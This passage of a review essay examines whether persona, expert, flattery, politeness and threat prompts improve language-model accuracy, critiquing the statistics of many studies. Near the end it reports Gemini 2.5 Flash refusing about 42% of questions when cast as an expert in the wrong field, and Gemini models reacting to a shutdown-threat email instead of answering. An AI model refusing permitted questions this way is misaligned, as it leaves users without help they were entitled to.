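Asking models to reason step by step also seems to have lost much of its effect. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested "Let's think step by step" on six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, using 750 hand-checked questions. The average improvement was 0%. GPT-4o's replies grew from 531 to 931 characters, but its accuracy barely changed. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to reason by default, which would make the request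 redundant. That can't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 often didn't reason by default and also showed no significant gain. Their five benchmarks also left out Last Letter, Coin Flip and Object Tracking, where the request had worked best.

### Choosing between an answer with a role and one without

Because a persona fixes some answers and breaks others, a method that could identify the better answer would score higher than either prompt alone. Kim and colleagues built such a method, called Jekyll & Hyde. The model first names a job suited to the question, such as accountant for a problem about sharing profits. It then answers twice, once in that role and once without it. If the answers differ, the model judges which solution is better. Models often favour whichever solution they read first, so the procedure repeats the comparison with the order reversed. It accepts a verdict only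 when both comparisons give the same result, and stops after five attempts.

With GPT-4, the method raised average accuracy over the twelve benchmarks from 76.2% to 86.2%, a gain of 9.98 points that Kim and colleagues present as their main result. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the new method, since a fixed persona alone raised the average to 84.1%. Nearly all of that increase came from Last Letter and Coin Flip. Choosing a persona for each question raised the average to 84.7%, and the judge added the last 1.5 points. With Llama 3, the whole procedure gained 2.2 points over the plain prompt.

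The judge's contribution may have nothing to do with personas. A model that answers a question twice and picks the better attempt will often beat a single attempt, regardless of the prompts. Here the judge must also solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, which adds another attempt.

Kim and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of extra attempts by sampling several answers with the plain prompt and taking the most common one. On AQuA with GPT-4, this voting method scored 70.9% and Jekyll & Hyde scored 76.9%, each with about four calls to the model. But Jekyll & Hyde adds a persona and also replaces the vote with a judge, so the comparison can't show that the persona mattered. Testing that would require the judge to choose between two answers that were both written without a persona.

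An appendix reports an experiment close to this test, using GPT-3.5 on AQuA. The researchers replaced the persona with a sentence that assigns no role and only tells the model to solve the math question correctly. On this one benchmark, almost all of the benefit remained. Used alone, the replacement sentence scored 65.35% and the persona scored 65.75%, a difference of one question. Within the full procedure, the version with the persona got 177 of the 254 questions right, and the version without any persona got 175.

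*Persona Switch* applies the same idea within a single answer. At each step, the model drafts the next paragraph of its reasoning twice, once with the role prompt and once without. A program keeps the draft with the higher confidence, measured by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices for each token (a word or piece of a word). Average accuracy was higher than with the plain prompt by 3.1 points for Gemma 2, 5.1 for Llama 3.2 and 4.8 for Llama 3.1, even though the role prompt alone had lowered it for all three.

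Kim and colleagues ran controls to help separate the effect of mixing drafts from the effect of role-play. Picking a draft at random at each step beat the plain prompt by about one point on Llama 3.2 and 1.7 on Llama 3.1. They also replaced the role-play draft with a second plain draft whose words the model picked with some randomness. With the best of the random settings, Llama 3.2 got 113 AQuA questions right, against 114 with the role. On Last Letter it got 349 of 500, against 364. The researchers conclude that the role leads to distinctly different reasoning that a random redraft can't match. The 15-question difference on Last Letter is some evidence for this, but a three-point gap on 500 questions could easily be chance.

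### Studies without a plain baseline

Two other studies from 2023 don't measure how much a persona improves accuracy, though people often cite them alongside Kong and colleagues' study as evidence for expert personas.

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues asked MMLU questions in the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" Some personas were experts in the question's subject, such as a "high school computer science expert". Others were experts in related or unrelated subjects. On average, the open model Vicuna-13B did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated one.

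The study has no condition without a persona. Salewski and colleagues' neutral score is an average over "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". A model playing an average student may perform below its ability, so an expert's lead over this group could come from the expert persona raising scores, the student personas lowering them, or both. For ChatGPT, experts from related subjects did only as well as the neutral personas.

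Salewski and colleagues took the model's answer from the first token it produced, leaving no room for written reasoning. Accuracy still differed between roles, so a role can affect it without triggering a visible chain of thought. They suggest that the expert's title may help by identifying the subject of the question. Scores rose when they switched to MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject. But the expert roles ranked in the same order under that prompt, so naming the subject can't explain the whole effect.

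In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write an expert biography for every request, rather than using just a job title. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the biography described the model as a physicist with a long list of qualifications. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and rated the one written with a biography better 48.5% of the time and the plain one better 23% of the time.

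These results are a judge model's preferences, and the study includes no benchmark with an answer key. The answers GPT-4 preferred were also longer, with an average of 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues take the length as a sign of thoroughness, but a judge model may rate answers higher just for being longer. When they replaced the biography with one line telling the model to imagine it was an expert in the field, the average length stayed at about 109 words.

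The biographies also contain much of the content of a good answer. The physicist's biography mentions protons, neutrons, electrons in shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The answer written with it discusses those forces, which the plain answer leaves out. In effect, GPT-3.5 drafted an outline and then wrote from it, and the same outline without the physicist persona might have worked as well.

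Vaugrante and colleagues later tested whether expert prompts of this kind improve accuracy, with the same six models and 750 questions they used to test the instruction to think step by step. Accuracy improved by 1% on average. If the prompts had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

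## Experiments with many roles across many models

In some experiments, researchers give many models the same list of short, plain roles and compare each role with a run that has no persona. This avoids the hints and instructions that a role written for a single benchmark can include along with the job title. Researchers can then measure how much a role changes scores on average and test whether they could have predicted which role to pick.

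### A list of 162 roles

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Most of the roles are occupations, such as lawyer, dentist and blacksmith, and 50 are relationships, such as mother, boss and close friend. The list also has several kinds of AI, including the "helpful assistant" of the title.

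Each role appeared in four prompts. Two assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer" and "Imagine you are a lawyer"), and two assigned it to the audience ("You are talking to a lawyer" and "Imagine you are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt had no role. Each model gave about 1.56 million answers. All nine models were open and came from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The main results come from six of them, and the researchers used other sizes of Qwen2.5 to test whether scale had an effect.

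The chat models had to reply with only the number of the chosen option, so a role couldn't raise the score by getting the model to write out its reasoning. Writing out reasoning probably accounted for the largest gains in the 2023 role-play experiments. The results here show whether a role helps a model pick the right answer directly, but are less informative about problems that a model has to work through.

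To separate the roles from the models, Zheng and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of each role while allowing for some models being better than others. In simplified form,

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{role}} + u_{\text{model}} + \text{error}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the typical accuracy without a role, $u_{\text{model}}$ is how far a particular model's accuracy is above or below that, and $\beta_{\text{role}}$ is the gain or loss from the role. No role had a gain significantly above zero. Some roles lowered accuracy on particular models, as "ecologist" did on Mistral. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had more of these losses than the smaller models. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on the 7-billion-parameter or 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

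The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. If a role switches 10% of answers between right and wrong, a single paired comparison on 2,410 questions reliably detects only gains of about 1.8 points or more. Pooling several models and four wordings improves on that, but the regression has no term for the individual question, so it probably loses some of the precision gained by comparing answers to the same question. If the roles made no difference, about four of the 162 should have looked significantly better than the control by chance, but none did. Either this loss of precision made the test conservative or the roles slightly lowered accuracy on average.

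Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't. The regression coefficient was 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points, and was statistically significant. On law questions, a lawyer persona outperforms a doctor persona by about one question in 250, but the study gives no evidence that it outperforms the control, which had no persona.

The researchers also looked for features that predict which roles do better. Roles with more common names scored slightly higher, but the correlation between a name's frequency in books and accuracy was at most 0.17. Similarity in meaning between the role prompt and the question was a better predictor on some models. Its correlation with accuracy reached 0.39 on Qwen2.5-7B, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between roles, but was only 0.02 on Qwen2.5-72B. Lower perplexity, which means that the model assigns the prompt a higher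 probability, went with higher accuracy on FLAN-T5 and Mistral but lower accuracy on Llama and Qwen. In a regression that combined all three features, each was statistically significant and similarity was by far the clearest predictor, but none is strong enough to guide the choice of a role.

Telling the model who its audience was worked slightly better than telling it who it was. *Who's Asking?* (2025) reports larger effects from describing the person who asks the question. Descriptions unrelated to the question typically lowered accuracy, while those that fit the topic sometimes raised it. The largest drop was 55% of the baseline score, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

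### A conclusion that reversed

Zheng and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in the first version of their paper, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, from November 2023. They wrote that adding interpersonal roles consistently improved performance. The final version, from October 2024, has the subtitle "Personas in System Prompts Do Not Improve Performances of Large Language Models".

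Both versions tested 162 roles, and the number of questions barely changed, from 2,457 to 2,410. The number of models rose from three to nine, including newer ones, so the change of models is the most obvious candidate for the reversal. The researchers don't explain the reversal in the final paper. In the results, masculine roles do slightly worse than feminine ones, but the ethics section reports that they do better, which may be a remnant of the earlier draft.

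In October 2026, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the old conclusion in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, describing earlier work on social roles in system prompts as finding that roles like "friend" or "teacher" outperform a generic helpful assistant. The 2023 version of that earlier paper reported this, but the version that replaced it did not.

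### The best role for each question

Zheng and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model answered it correctly under at least one role. This raised accuracy well above the control on the four models they tried, which seems to show that roles have a large untapped benefit. They concluded that certain personas can lead to the correct answer for each question, but that finding them is difficult.

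But picking the best of many answers raises the score even if the roles do nothing. If a model has probability $q$ of answering a question correctly on each try, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent tries is correct is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

A program that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25%. If it guessed 162 times on each question and only the best guess counted, it would score almost 100%.

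A more realistic model answers some questions correctly every time and others only some of the time. In the example below, no role improves accuracy, and the model's answers vary only by chance.

| Kind of question | Number | Correct with one role | Correct with the best of 5 | Correct with the best of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Right half the time | 10 | 5 | 9.7 | 10 |
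| Right one time in ten | 10 | 1 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Never right | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 68.8 | 75 |

If a model's answers under different roles were independent, the best of 162 useless roles would appear to gain 14 points. Real answers are not independent, because the question stays the same and the prompt changes by only a word or two. But even if the answers under 162 roles varied only as much as five independent tries, the apparent gain would be almost 8 points. Nobody could obtain this gain in practice, because choosing the best role requires knowing the correct answer.

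A fairer test would repeat the procedure with 162 paraphrases of one neutral sentence, taking the best answer to each question. Only a gain beyond what the paraphrases produce could come from the roles. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a control, so their large gain could come partly or entirely from having many tries at each question.

Their attempts to choose a role without seeing the answer are more informative. They split the questions into sets for training, validation and testing, and compared several methods with picking a role at random:

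- using the role that had done best on the training questions
- choosing the role whose prompt was most similar in meaning to the question
- training a small language model to identify the subject, then using the best role from that subject
- training a small language model to predict directly which roles would succeed

Most of the methods did only marginally better than a random role, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. Failure to recognise the topic can't be the main problem, because the subject classifier was right 78.1% of the time. The results are what one would expect if most of the gain from picking the best role for each question were luck, which wouldn't carry over to new questions.

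Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar result on open-ended questions. For each of 1,140 questions, they selected from 38 detailed expert prompts, and a judge model scored the answers out of five. The average score was 4.390 with no role and 4.382 with the best selection method, and the difference was not significant.

### Gains of up to 44 points

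Khan and colleagues report much larger benefits, with gains of up to 44 points. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks with prompts that gave the model an expert role, such as mathematician or polymath, and told it to think step by step. They compared these prompts with the question alone and with "Let's think step by step".

The tables show only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. That is the best of 24 combinations for three of the smaller GPT models and the best of six for the open models. On a test as short as AQuA, the best of several equally good prompts can look a few points better than the baseline by chance.

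The researchers' second experiment gives some idea of how much the choice mattered. Each model named a single role for the benchmark, so the researchers could choose only between three positions. On AQuA, the role prompt beat both baselines for nine of the 20 models, compared with 15 when the researchers could also choose between listed roles. The models may have named worse roles than those on the list, but having fewer tries would also produce this drop.

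The 44-point gain probably has another cause, possibly scoring errors. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 23.2% on AQuA when told to think step by step and 67.3% with the expert role. The first score is close to the 20% expected from random guessing, but the same model solved about 86% of GSM8K's word problems with no role, so it should do much better than chance on algebra. The scoring program took the earliest text that fitted the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E. If a reply discussed option A before choosing D, the program could have recorded the answer as A. In another test, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 3.9% on AQuA when given the role of a poet. That is far below chance, which also suggests that the program often failed to find the model's answer.

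Khan and colleagues also varied the word "expert" on six models and three benchmarks. Removing it lowered 15 of the 18 scores, replacing it with "top" lowered 16, and replacing it with "amateur" lowered all 18. They conclude that explicit claims of expertise matter. But they compared each variant with the role and position that had scored best with the word "expert". The best score in a set usually includes some luck, so almost any change would be likely to lower it. The result for "amateur" is harder to explain this way, because on most of the 18 comparisons it lowered the score more than deleting "expert" did.

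The researchers acknowledge running no paired significance tests and advise caution about single-digit gains on small datasets. They tested no reasoning models.

### Roles compared with paraphrases

Testing paraphrases alongside roles helps show whether a role does more than change the wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested seven models on a different list of 162 personas, which included religions, ideologies and political figures as well as jobs. Their control was "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Differences in results among those 30 prompts should reflect sensitivity to wording, since the meaning hardly changes.

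Scores varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, for every model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best persona scored 38.56 points higher than its worst, "person with fascism ideology". GPT-4 varied much less, with a gap of 4.58 points between its best and worst personas when averaged over three benchmarks. Personas can change scores, but a wide range doesn't mean that any of them beats the baseline.

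On MMLU as a whole, averaged over the models, the run with no persona ranked above all 162 personas and all 30 versions of "helpful assistant". The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were, but it is strong evidence against a general benefit from adding a persona.

The results were more mixed when the researchers looked only at questions in a persona's own field.

| Subject | Rank with no persona | Average rank of matching personas | Rank of best matching persona |
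|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 (one persona) | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

In three of the four subjects, the best matching persona ranked above no persona. Except in psychology, which had only one candidate, this again means choosing the winner after seeing the scores. A user who picked a matching persona at random would have done slightly worse on average in law and computer science, and far worse in health, where the 11 candidates included surgeon, nurse and veterinarian.

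### Expertise advantage, robustness and fidelity

In a 2025 study, Luz de Araujo and colleagues specified what a well-behaved model should do with a persona and measured how often models did it, rather than only asking which personas change scores. They tested nine open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families at temperature zero. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on knowledge, logic and mathematics, all with answers that a program could check.

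Their first measure, expertise advantage, is the gain $\mathrm{Adv}(p,T)$ defined earlier, where the persona $p$ is an expert in the task's subject. They argue that this gain should never be negative. A good model should show its full ability by default, so an expert persona doesn't have to help, but it shouldn't hurt performance.

The second measure is robustness. A persona's name or favourite colour has nothing to do with algebra and shouldn't affect the score. For a set $I$ of irrelevant personas, robustness is the worst result that any of them produces:

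$$\mathrm{Rob}(I,T)=\min_{p\in I}\mathrm{Adv}(p,T).$$

The researchers used twelve names, such as "Your name is Gustavo", and six colours. The ideal value is zero.

Fidelity, the third measure, is about relevant details. A persona with a graduate education should do at least as well as one with a primary education, and an expert in the subject should do better than an expert in something else. The researchers put the personas in the expected order and compared it with the order of their scores, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. For $k$ personas with no ties,

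$$\mathrm{Fid}=\tau=\frac{C-D}{k(k-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the expected order and $D$ is the number in the reverse order. A value of 1 means that the scores follow the expected order exactly, and −1 means that they reverse it. If three experts should rank broad, focused, niche from worst to best, but the focused expert comes out on top and the niche one second, two pairs are in order and one is reversed, so fidelity is one third.

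The expert personas came in two forms. Static experts, such as "You are an expert in physics", stayed the same for a whole task. For the other form, Gemma 2 27B read each question and wrote three expert personas for it, from broad to niche. For a question about a cart colliding with another object, the examples given to Gemma list experts in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions.

Personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The researchers count a task as a success if the score rises significantly or doesn't change significantly. That standard is lenient for the smaller tasks. The logic puzzle task has only 200 questions, so a true loss of 5 points would often not be significant, and the task would count as a success.

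The results are less uniform when only significant changes are counted. With focused experts, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters improved on ten of the 27 tasks (37%) and got worse on none. With niche experts, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters got worse on six tasks and better on three. If the personas had no effect, each model would show, on average, less than one significant gain and less than one significant loss in 27 tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

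The effects also differed by subject, fairly consistently across models. Expert roles raised scores or left them unchanged on history questions, but lowered them or made no difference on physics and engineering questions. These results cast doubt on the idea that a prompt like "You are an expert in physics", which many guides recommend, gives a model access to better physics knowledge.

Fidelity for education was significant in 51% to 88% of tasks on the largest Llama and Gemma models, but rarely on the smaller ones or on any Qwen model. For specialization, 74% to 88% of results were not significant. In regressions that pooled all the models and tasks, and so could detect smaller effects, each step up in education added 0.7 points, each step closer to the task's subject added 0.2, and each step in specialization added 0.8.

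The education figure implies a difference of about 3.5 points over the five steps from an uneducated persona to one with a graduate education, although the graduate persona did not fall in the expected order. A model playing an uneducated person may give worse answers than it otherwise would, so this difference doesn't show that an educated persona helps.

### The worst of twelve names

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that names and colours significantly affected scores in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, with drops of almost 30 points. They conclude that models are highly sensitive to irrelevant details, but part of this result comes from how they define robustness.

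Taking the minimum over twelve names biases the result downward, just as picking the best of many useless roles biases it upward. If no name had any effect, the lowest of twelve independent results would average about 1.6 standard errors below zero. On a task with 500 questions where 20% are discordant, this is a drop of about 3.3 points. Because all the names share one baseline run, the drop is probably closer to 2.3 points.

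Without a correction, the same selection also makes false alarms more common. The table gives the chance that at least one of several harmless personas appears significantly worse than the baseline.

| Irrelevant personas | Chance of a false alarm if independent | Chance if they share a noisy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Six colours | 14% | About 10% |
| Twelve names | 26% | About 16% |

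The lowest result in the study, 14% of tasks affected by colours on the smallest Qwen model, is therefore about what chance would produce. The highest results, 59% for colours on Llama 3.1-70B and 59% for names on Llama 3.1-8B, are several times the rate of false alarms. A drop of almost 30 points is far too large to be chance, even on the task with 200 questions. It could have occurred because the format of the answers changed and the scoring program failed to read them.

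The researchers also fitted a regression to the gap between each type of persona and the baseline, and found significant losses for names and colours. This is better evidence of real harm than the worst-case measure, provided that it covers all the names and not only the worst one. It also fits the MMLU ranking by Luz de Araujo and Roth, in which using no persona came first. Adding an irrelevant line seems to lower accuracy slightly on average.

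Robustness was significantly positive on between 3% and 14% of tasks, depending on the model, which means that every irrelevant persona beat the baseline on those tasks. The content of the persona is very unlikely to be the reason, since all the names or all the colours helped. Having any line before the question may have helped, or the baseline run may have scored low by chance. An expert persona would probably have looked helpful on the same tasks too.

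### Attempts to make models ignore irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added rules to the prompt, telling the model to use its persona's expertise, match the persona's level of knowledge and not let irrelevant attributes influence the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in the persona. The third combined the rules with the revision.

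Across all nine models, the remedies didn't improve robustness, and they increased the number of tasks in which expert personas lowered the score. But on the two largest models, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, they brought robustness significantly closer to zero and kept the advantage of expert personas. Smaller models may have had trouble with the longer instructions.

Revising an existing answer also reduced fidelity. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which the model stays close to its first answer whatever persona it adopts next. Anchoring would also explain some of the improvement in robustness, because a name can have little effect on a model that hardly revises its answer. For a user who only wants correct answers, leaving the irrelevant details out of the prompt is simpler than any of these methods.

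### Generic and question-specific experts

Zheng and colleagues conclude that personas do not improve performance, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) report that expert personas usually have positive or non-significant effects. Much of the apparent disagreement between these two main studies comes from how the researchers interpret a result of no significant change. Zheng's team was looking for an improvement and counted such a result against personas, while Luz de Araujo's team required only that expert personas do no harm and counted it as a success.

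The two studies got very similar results where they measured the same thing. In the 2025 study, an expert in the subject is two steps above an expert in an unrelated one, a difference of 0.4 points at 0.2 points per step. Zheng's team found the same 0.4-point difference between matching and non-matching roles, using different questions and mostly different models. Results for generic experts were also similar. Zheng's team found no significant gain from any occupation, and in the 2025 regression the effects were positive but not significant for static experts and for the broad experts written for each question.

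More specific personas, which Zheng's team didn't test, were the exception. Focused and niche experts produced significant gains over no persona in the 2025 regression. Scores rose 0.8 points with each step in specificity, so niche experts scored about 1.6 points higher than broad ones.

This gain may have little to do with being an expert. Another model has already identified the question's topic, so "You are an expert in elastic collisions" indicates which part of physics the answering model needs. Some of the personas also include instructions for doing the task correctly. In one task, models must answer from a passage even where it contradicts well-known facts. For a question of this kind, one of the examples shown to Gemma describes an expert in applying information from text passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge".

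The model that wrote the personas was also larger than six of the nine models that were given them, so some of the gain could come from a stronger model's hints to a weaker one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the benefit of these personas grew with model size, and Llama 3.1-70B did well with hints from a model less than half as large. To find out whether the persona itself contributes anything, researchers would need to compare "You are an expert in elastic collisions" with "This question is about elastic collisions". Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test a topic label like the second prompt.

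## "World-class expert" prompts on graduate-level questions

Most prompts in the experiments with many roles were plain, such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are an expert in physics". Basil and colleagues used "world-class expert" prompts, which are closer to "You are the best scientist in the world", on questions that real experts answer much better than non-experts.

The study tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. They answered the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro under twelve prompts. One prompt was a baseline with no persona. Eight described a world-class expert in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three gave the model a low-ability persona: a layperson, a toddler, or a young child "who thinks they understand the world but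 sometimes mixes things up". Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, for 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

### Results for the expert personas

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably raised any model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona produced a significant gain for five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues found nine significant losses. (Some of the nine may come from the low-ability personas, so they don't necessarily all count against experts.)

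Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, with modest gains on MMLU-Pro from five expert personas. The engineering expert raised its score by 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8 with the margin of error). The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gain on that benchmark.

The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond came from giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the persona of a young child who mixes things up. It scored 9.8 points higher than with no persona. Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, but it may also be luck. If they compared all eleven personas with the baseline on all six models, they made 66 comparisons on this benchmark. A difference this large would occur by chance 0.5% of the time in a single comparison, but about 28% of the time in at least one of 66 independent comparisons.

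The margin of error puts the young child persona's gain between 2.9 and 16.4 points, a wide range for 4,950 answers per prompt. Randomness between runs could move the difference by only about 2 points either way, so most of the remaining uncertainty presumably comes from the small number of questions. If the expert comparisons were about as precise, the study could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points. It is therefore good evidence against a large, general benefit from expert personas, but it can't rule out a small one.

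Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the role shouldn't matter for factual work, since a lawyer and a doctor would give the same answer if asked for the capital of the UK. That argument applies less clearly to GPQA Diamond, where human experts score nearly twice as high as non-experts. But telling a model that it is a physicist doesn't change its training, so the prompt could help only if the model would otherwise fail to use something it had learned.

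### Low-ability personas and mismatched experts

Low-ability personas had clearer effects. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson personas lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models.

Basil and colleagues also tested whether the expert's field had to match the question. For a physics question, they compared prompts that named a physics expert, an expert in a neighbouring field (mathematics) and an expert in an unrelated field (economics). On GPQA Diamond, none of the three types of prompt scored significantly better than the baseline.

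When prompted to act as an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer. It declined in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, or 42%, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model with this refusal rate can't score above 58%, even if all its other answers are correct. A customer service chatbot told that it is a tax expert could similarly refuse questions about other subjects.

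### A baseline that already contains praise

The baseline's default system prompt called the model "a very intelligent assistant". The study therefore measures what a world-class expert role adds to mild praise, and doesn't compare either with a prompt that has no praise. If "very intelligent" already provides all the benefit praise can give, the expert prompts would add nothing even though praise works.

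That possibility seems fairly remote, since removing the line made no noticeable difference in the Wharton group's earlier tests.

The expert prompts also combine a field, a claim of deep knowledge and the word "world-class". Basil and colleagues didn't test a plainer version, such as "You are a physics expert", so they can't isolate the effect of "world-class". For example, if the role raised scores slightly and the superlative lowered them slightly, the two effects could cancel out. Kong and colleagues' "excellent" math teacher prompt has the same problem.

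### Flattery compared with no prefix

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) report the closest published test of praise against no praise. They took ten MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects and placed different openings before them, from extreme flattery to threats. One flattering opening was "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", followed by a statement that the model's wisdom and logic were beyond question and a polite request to answer. The neutral condition had no opening. Four models answered the 570 questions ten times in each tone.

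A second study, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), gave the same four models 570 questions drawn in the same way, but told them to reason step by step before answering. The flattery was worded differently, beginning "Oh flawless, brilliant system". The table shows how much flattery changed accuracy in each study.

| Model | No opening | Flattery | Change (points) | Change in the second study, with written reasoning (points) |
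|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 80.8% | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 78.1% | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.8% | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 60.5% | −10.4 | −1.4 |

In the first study, flattery made little difference to the two larger models and significantly lowered the accuracy of the two smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 59 fewer questions correctly, a far larger drop than chance would explain. The polite request at the end of the flattery can't be responsible, because the same model scored 72.6% with very polite openings that contained no praise.

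The loss almost disappeared in the second study, and there are two plausible reasons. Writing out its reasoning may make a model less likely to be distracted by irrelevant text. Alternatively, the program in the first study may have misread some of the answers. If a reply began by thanking the user for the compliment, a program looking for a letter from A to D could pick up the wrong one. Answers were much easier to extract correctly in the second study because every reply had to end with the word "CONCLUSION" and a letter.

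The second study is also complicated to interpret because its neutral condition asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", and all the models had a system prompt that called them an AI tutor. It therefore compares flattery with a dry instruction, with a role present in both conditions.

The wording of the neutral prompt matters more for the study's finding on reply length. Flattery made Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's replies 59% longer than the neutral prompt did, and the other three models' replies 8% to 16% longer. Users who pay by the token would pay more for the same answers. Kumar and Dobariya attribute such differences to tone, but the neutral prompt's request for a single letter also encourages a short reply, so its wording may account for much of the gap.

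Neither study found that flattery raised scores by even one point. Both put the praise in the user's message, and praise in a developer's system prompt might have a different effect.

### "Expert", "top" and no adjective

The test of the word "expert" by Khan and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to isolating the effect of a superlative. Comparing its "top" prompts with those that had no adjective is more informative, because neither had the unfair advantage that the "expert" prompts had.

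The role with "top" scored higher than the role with no adjective in 8 of the 18 comparisons and lower in 10. The average difference was less than a tenth of a point.

The individual differences ranged from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 7.1, so the average could hide real effects on particular models. It could also reflect noise, given the doubts about how the study's program read the answers. "Top" is a milder claim than "best in the world". Still, these figures give no evidence that telling a model it is a top mathematician, rather than just a mathematician, makes it more accurate.

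### Politeness and rudeness

Claims that rudeness improves accuracy often come from *Mind Your Tone* (2025), an earlier short paper with the same main title as the 2026 study. In its experiment, GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap equals two questions.

The gap almost vanished when Dobariya and Kumar reran a 50-question test in February 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts, 82.2% with very polite ones and 80.4% with neutral ones. On the 570 MMLU questions, it scored between 81.0% and 81.3% in each of these tones.

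In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) on a larger set of 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. The polite version opened with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", the rude version began with "You poor creature", and the neutral version added nothing to the question.

With subjects grouped into sciences and humanities, politeness changed accuracy by less than a point for every model, and none of those changes was significant. The largest effect in the grouped results came from rudeness, which lowered Llama's accuracy in the humanities by 1.9 points. Within single subjects, four of 54 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about three. In one of the four, politeness lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy in philosophy by 2.1 points.

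*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of politeness in three languages and found that the effects depended on the language and the model. Its results concern qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness, so they don't show whether politeness makes answers more accurate.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, tested this claim, along with offers of money. They compared eight prompt additions with a baseline on five models. The additions included offers of a thousand-dollar tip and a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy, and "This is very important to my career!" Each model answered all of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, 25 times per prompt.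 The system prompt again described the model as a very intelligent assistant.

On GPQA Diamond, five of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The effects were small. For example, the sentence about the user's career made a 4.0-point difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MMLU-Pro, ten of the 40 were significant, nine of them on the two Gemini models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference on either benchmark.

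Some of the largest losses came from a prompt written as an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right every time. Both Gemini models scored sharply lower on MMLU-Pro with this prompt because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

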